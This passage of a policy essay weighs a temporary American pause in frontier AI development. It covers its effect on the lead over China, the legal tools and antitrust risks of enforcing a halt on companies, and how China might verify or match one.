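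If American companies stopped releasing new models during a pause, China would have less to copy. Suppose, for illustration, that half of China's pace comes from following American work and that the effect is immediate. China would then advance 30 days during a 60-day halt instead of 60, and a lead of 210 days would fall to 180 instead of 150. The real effect would be slower, because Chinese developers could keep learning from models already released. It would also be smaller if American defences against distillation work. Anthropic says early evidence shows these defences cut the data distillers obtain by 90 to 99%, though it expects distillers to find ways round them.

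The same figures suggest that a partial limit on computing would shorten the American lead by less than it seems. A sixteenfold advantage is four doublings. If that advantage gives a 13-month lead and each doubling contributes equally, giving up half of American computing would eventually shorten the lead by a little over three months.

ChinaTalk concludes that limits on computing or on AI-run research would reduce the United States' lead, while longer delays before public release would roughly preserve it. That makes release delays a poor signal. A rival that saw new American models stop appearing could not tell whether the companies had paused development or were building a hidden advantage, so the initiator would need to combine a release delay with a limit on development.

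### The case that any pause hands over the lead

Sacks said that with a lead of only six to nine months, "every month counts". The Washington Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI* objects more bluntly that "unilateral disarmament does not work, especially for a country already under attack." It notes that four more countries have acquired nuclear weapons since the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and credits American protection, more than the treaty, with stopping others. It adds that no sane leader would give up advanced cyber tools while attacks are commonplace.

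AI acceleration strengthens this objection. If each model helps to build the next, a 60-day halt delays all later progress by 60 days, and each day of delay loses more progress as the pace rises. If the pace a year later were four times the ordinary one, the initiator would be 240 days of ordinary progress behind where it would have been, which is more than its present lead.

The side that pauses would fall behind its own forecast but stay ahead of China. If China is following the same path seven months behind, a two-month halt cuts its lag to five months, however steep the path becomes. If China is on a slower path because it has fewer chips, the gap in capability may still be wider after the pause than before. The announcement can also exempt cyber defence, which answers the Free Beacon's best point. The Free Beacon's treaty example concerns a permanent agreement among many countries, whereas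 a 60-day limit ends whether or not anyone else cooperates.

A lead is useful partly because it allows some caution. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues that a neck-and-neck race would push companies in both countries to release models without adequate safety work, and that talks with China go best when the American advantage is large. Amodei wants democracies to keep a lead "as large as possible", but he thinks an extra year or two for safety research could greatly reduce the danger. According to Kumari's *AI slow down* (2026), he accepts that the lead over China limits how far democracies can slow.

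The objection is correct for repeated pauses. Two complete halts without a reply from the rival would use up 120 days of a 210-day lead, and three would use up 180. An initiator should decide before the first announcement how much of its lead it will give up without a reply. It should probably keep that figure secret, since a hostile rival could otherwise wait until the initiator had lost that much.

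### Who can bind whom

Kennedy could stop American nuclear tests because his government carried them out. Private companies develop AI, so an American president who promised a halt would first need a way to make them comply.

The export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models showed some of the government's power. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals, including those living in the United States, from using the models, and Anthropic switched them off for everyone in response, as Fortune (2026) reported. The order's legal basis is secret. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) identifies the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as the most likely basis. That act lets the department privately inform a company by letter that it needs a licence for activities that may contribute to weapons of mass destruction.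 The department had often used such letters for chip sales to China, but never so broadly. It withdrew the order on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls* (2026).

This power is poorly suited to the first round because it controls who may have access to a technology and does not clearly let the government stop American staff from training a model in the United States. IFP thinks the government could enforce limits at home today by threatening legal action, though this might put American companies at a disadvantage. For a 60-day limit, it may be quickest for the government to ask each company separately for a public commitment and pay for the idle site. A longer programme would need an act of Congress.

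The companies would take a legal risk if they agreed on a limit among themselves. The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, prohibits agreements in restraint of trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", which weighs benefits against harms, but they usually condemn agreements to restrict output without considering any justification. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, thinks courts could treat a joint pause as an agreement to restrict output. Even under the rule of reason, safety might not be a defence. An engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low prices endangered the public, and the Supreme Court rejected that defence.

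Felstead applies this to a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, the most developed proposal for a joint pause. Developers test their frontier models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer stops work on it and the others, once notified, stop work on similar models. They investigate and reduce the danger, and everyone resumes once the models meet agreed safety thresholds. The legal risk depends on how firmly they commit themselves:

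| Version of the scheme | Antitrust risk, on Felstead's account |
|---|---|
| Each company decides for itself, under public pressure | Little, because there is no agreement |
| Each company signs a separate contract with the same auditor, which runs the tests and triggers pauses | Easier to defend, but one company's failed test still halts another's work |
| The companies sign a formal agreement to pause together | High, because a court could treat it as a plain restriction of output |

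The features that would make a pause reliable, such as firm commitments, notification and penalties, are also the best evidence of an illegal agreement. *AI Pacing Agreements*, by the law firm Holland & Knight, advises that a promise to slow down together looks much worse to a court than a promise to fund safety research jointly while each company sets its own timetable. But the second promise would give Beijing no information it could check.

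David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, is less pessimistic. He argues that agreements to prevent a catastrophe increase output and are lawful, according to Clubic's *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir*. But companies still risk being sued. On 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay, four subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google for allegedly agreeing to slow down. The Korea Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) notes that the plaintiffs don't object to a company slowing down by itself. AI companies have asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption, which the Trump administration called "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

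A government that imposed the limit itself would avoid most of these legal problems. Felstead points out that companies obeying a binding law are not conspiring with one another. In this respect, the initiator's offer is easier to make lawful than the companies' own plans, provided Congress or an existing statute supports it.

Beijing probably has firmer control over its developers. Anthropic describes them as under the Communist Party's "jurisdiction and control", and the Center for American Progress thinks the party believes it can manage them, though neither source is neutral. But the White House claims that Moonshot, the company behind Kimi K3, trained the model on banned American chips in Thailand, so an order from Beijing to match the limits would have to cover computing that Chinese companies rent abroad. Beijing also cannot recall models that its companies have already released for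 anyone to download.

Chinese officials could perhaps stop a training run with a few phone calls, but outsiders would have little way of knowing. American companies face lawsuits, reporters and stock-market disclosure rules, so a secret breach by them is more likely to come out. Washington would therefore have good reason to ask China to start with a matching step visible from outside, such as an idle site, and to accept an unverified order from Beijing only in addition to that step.
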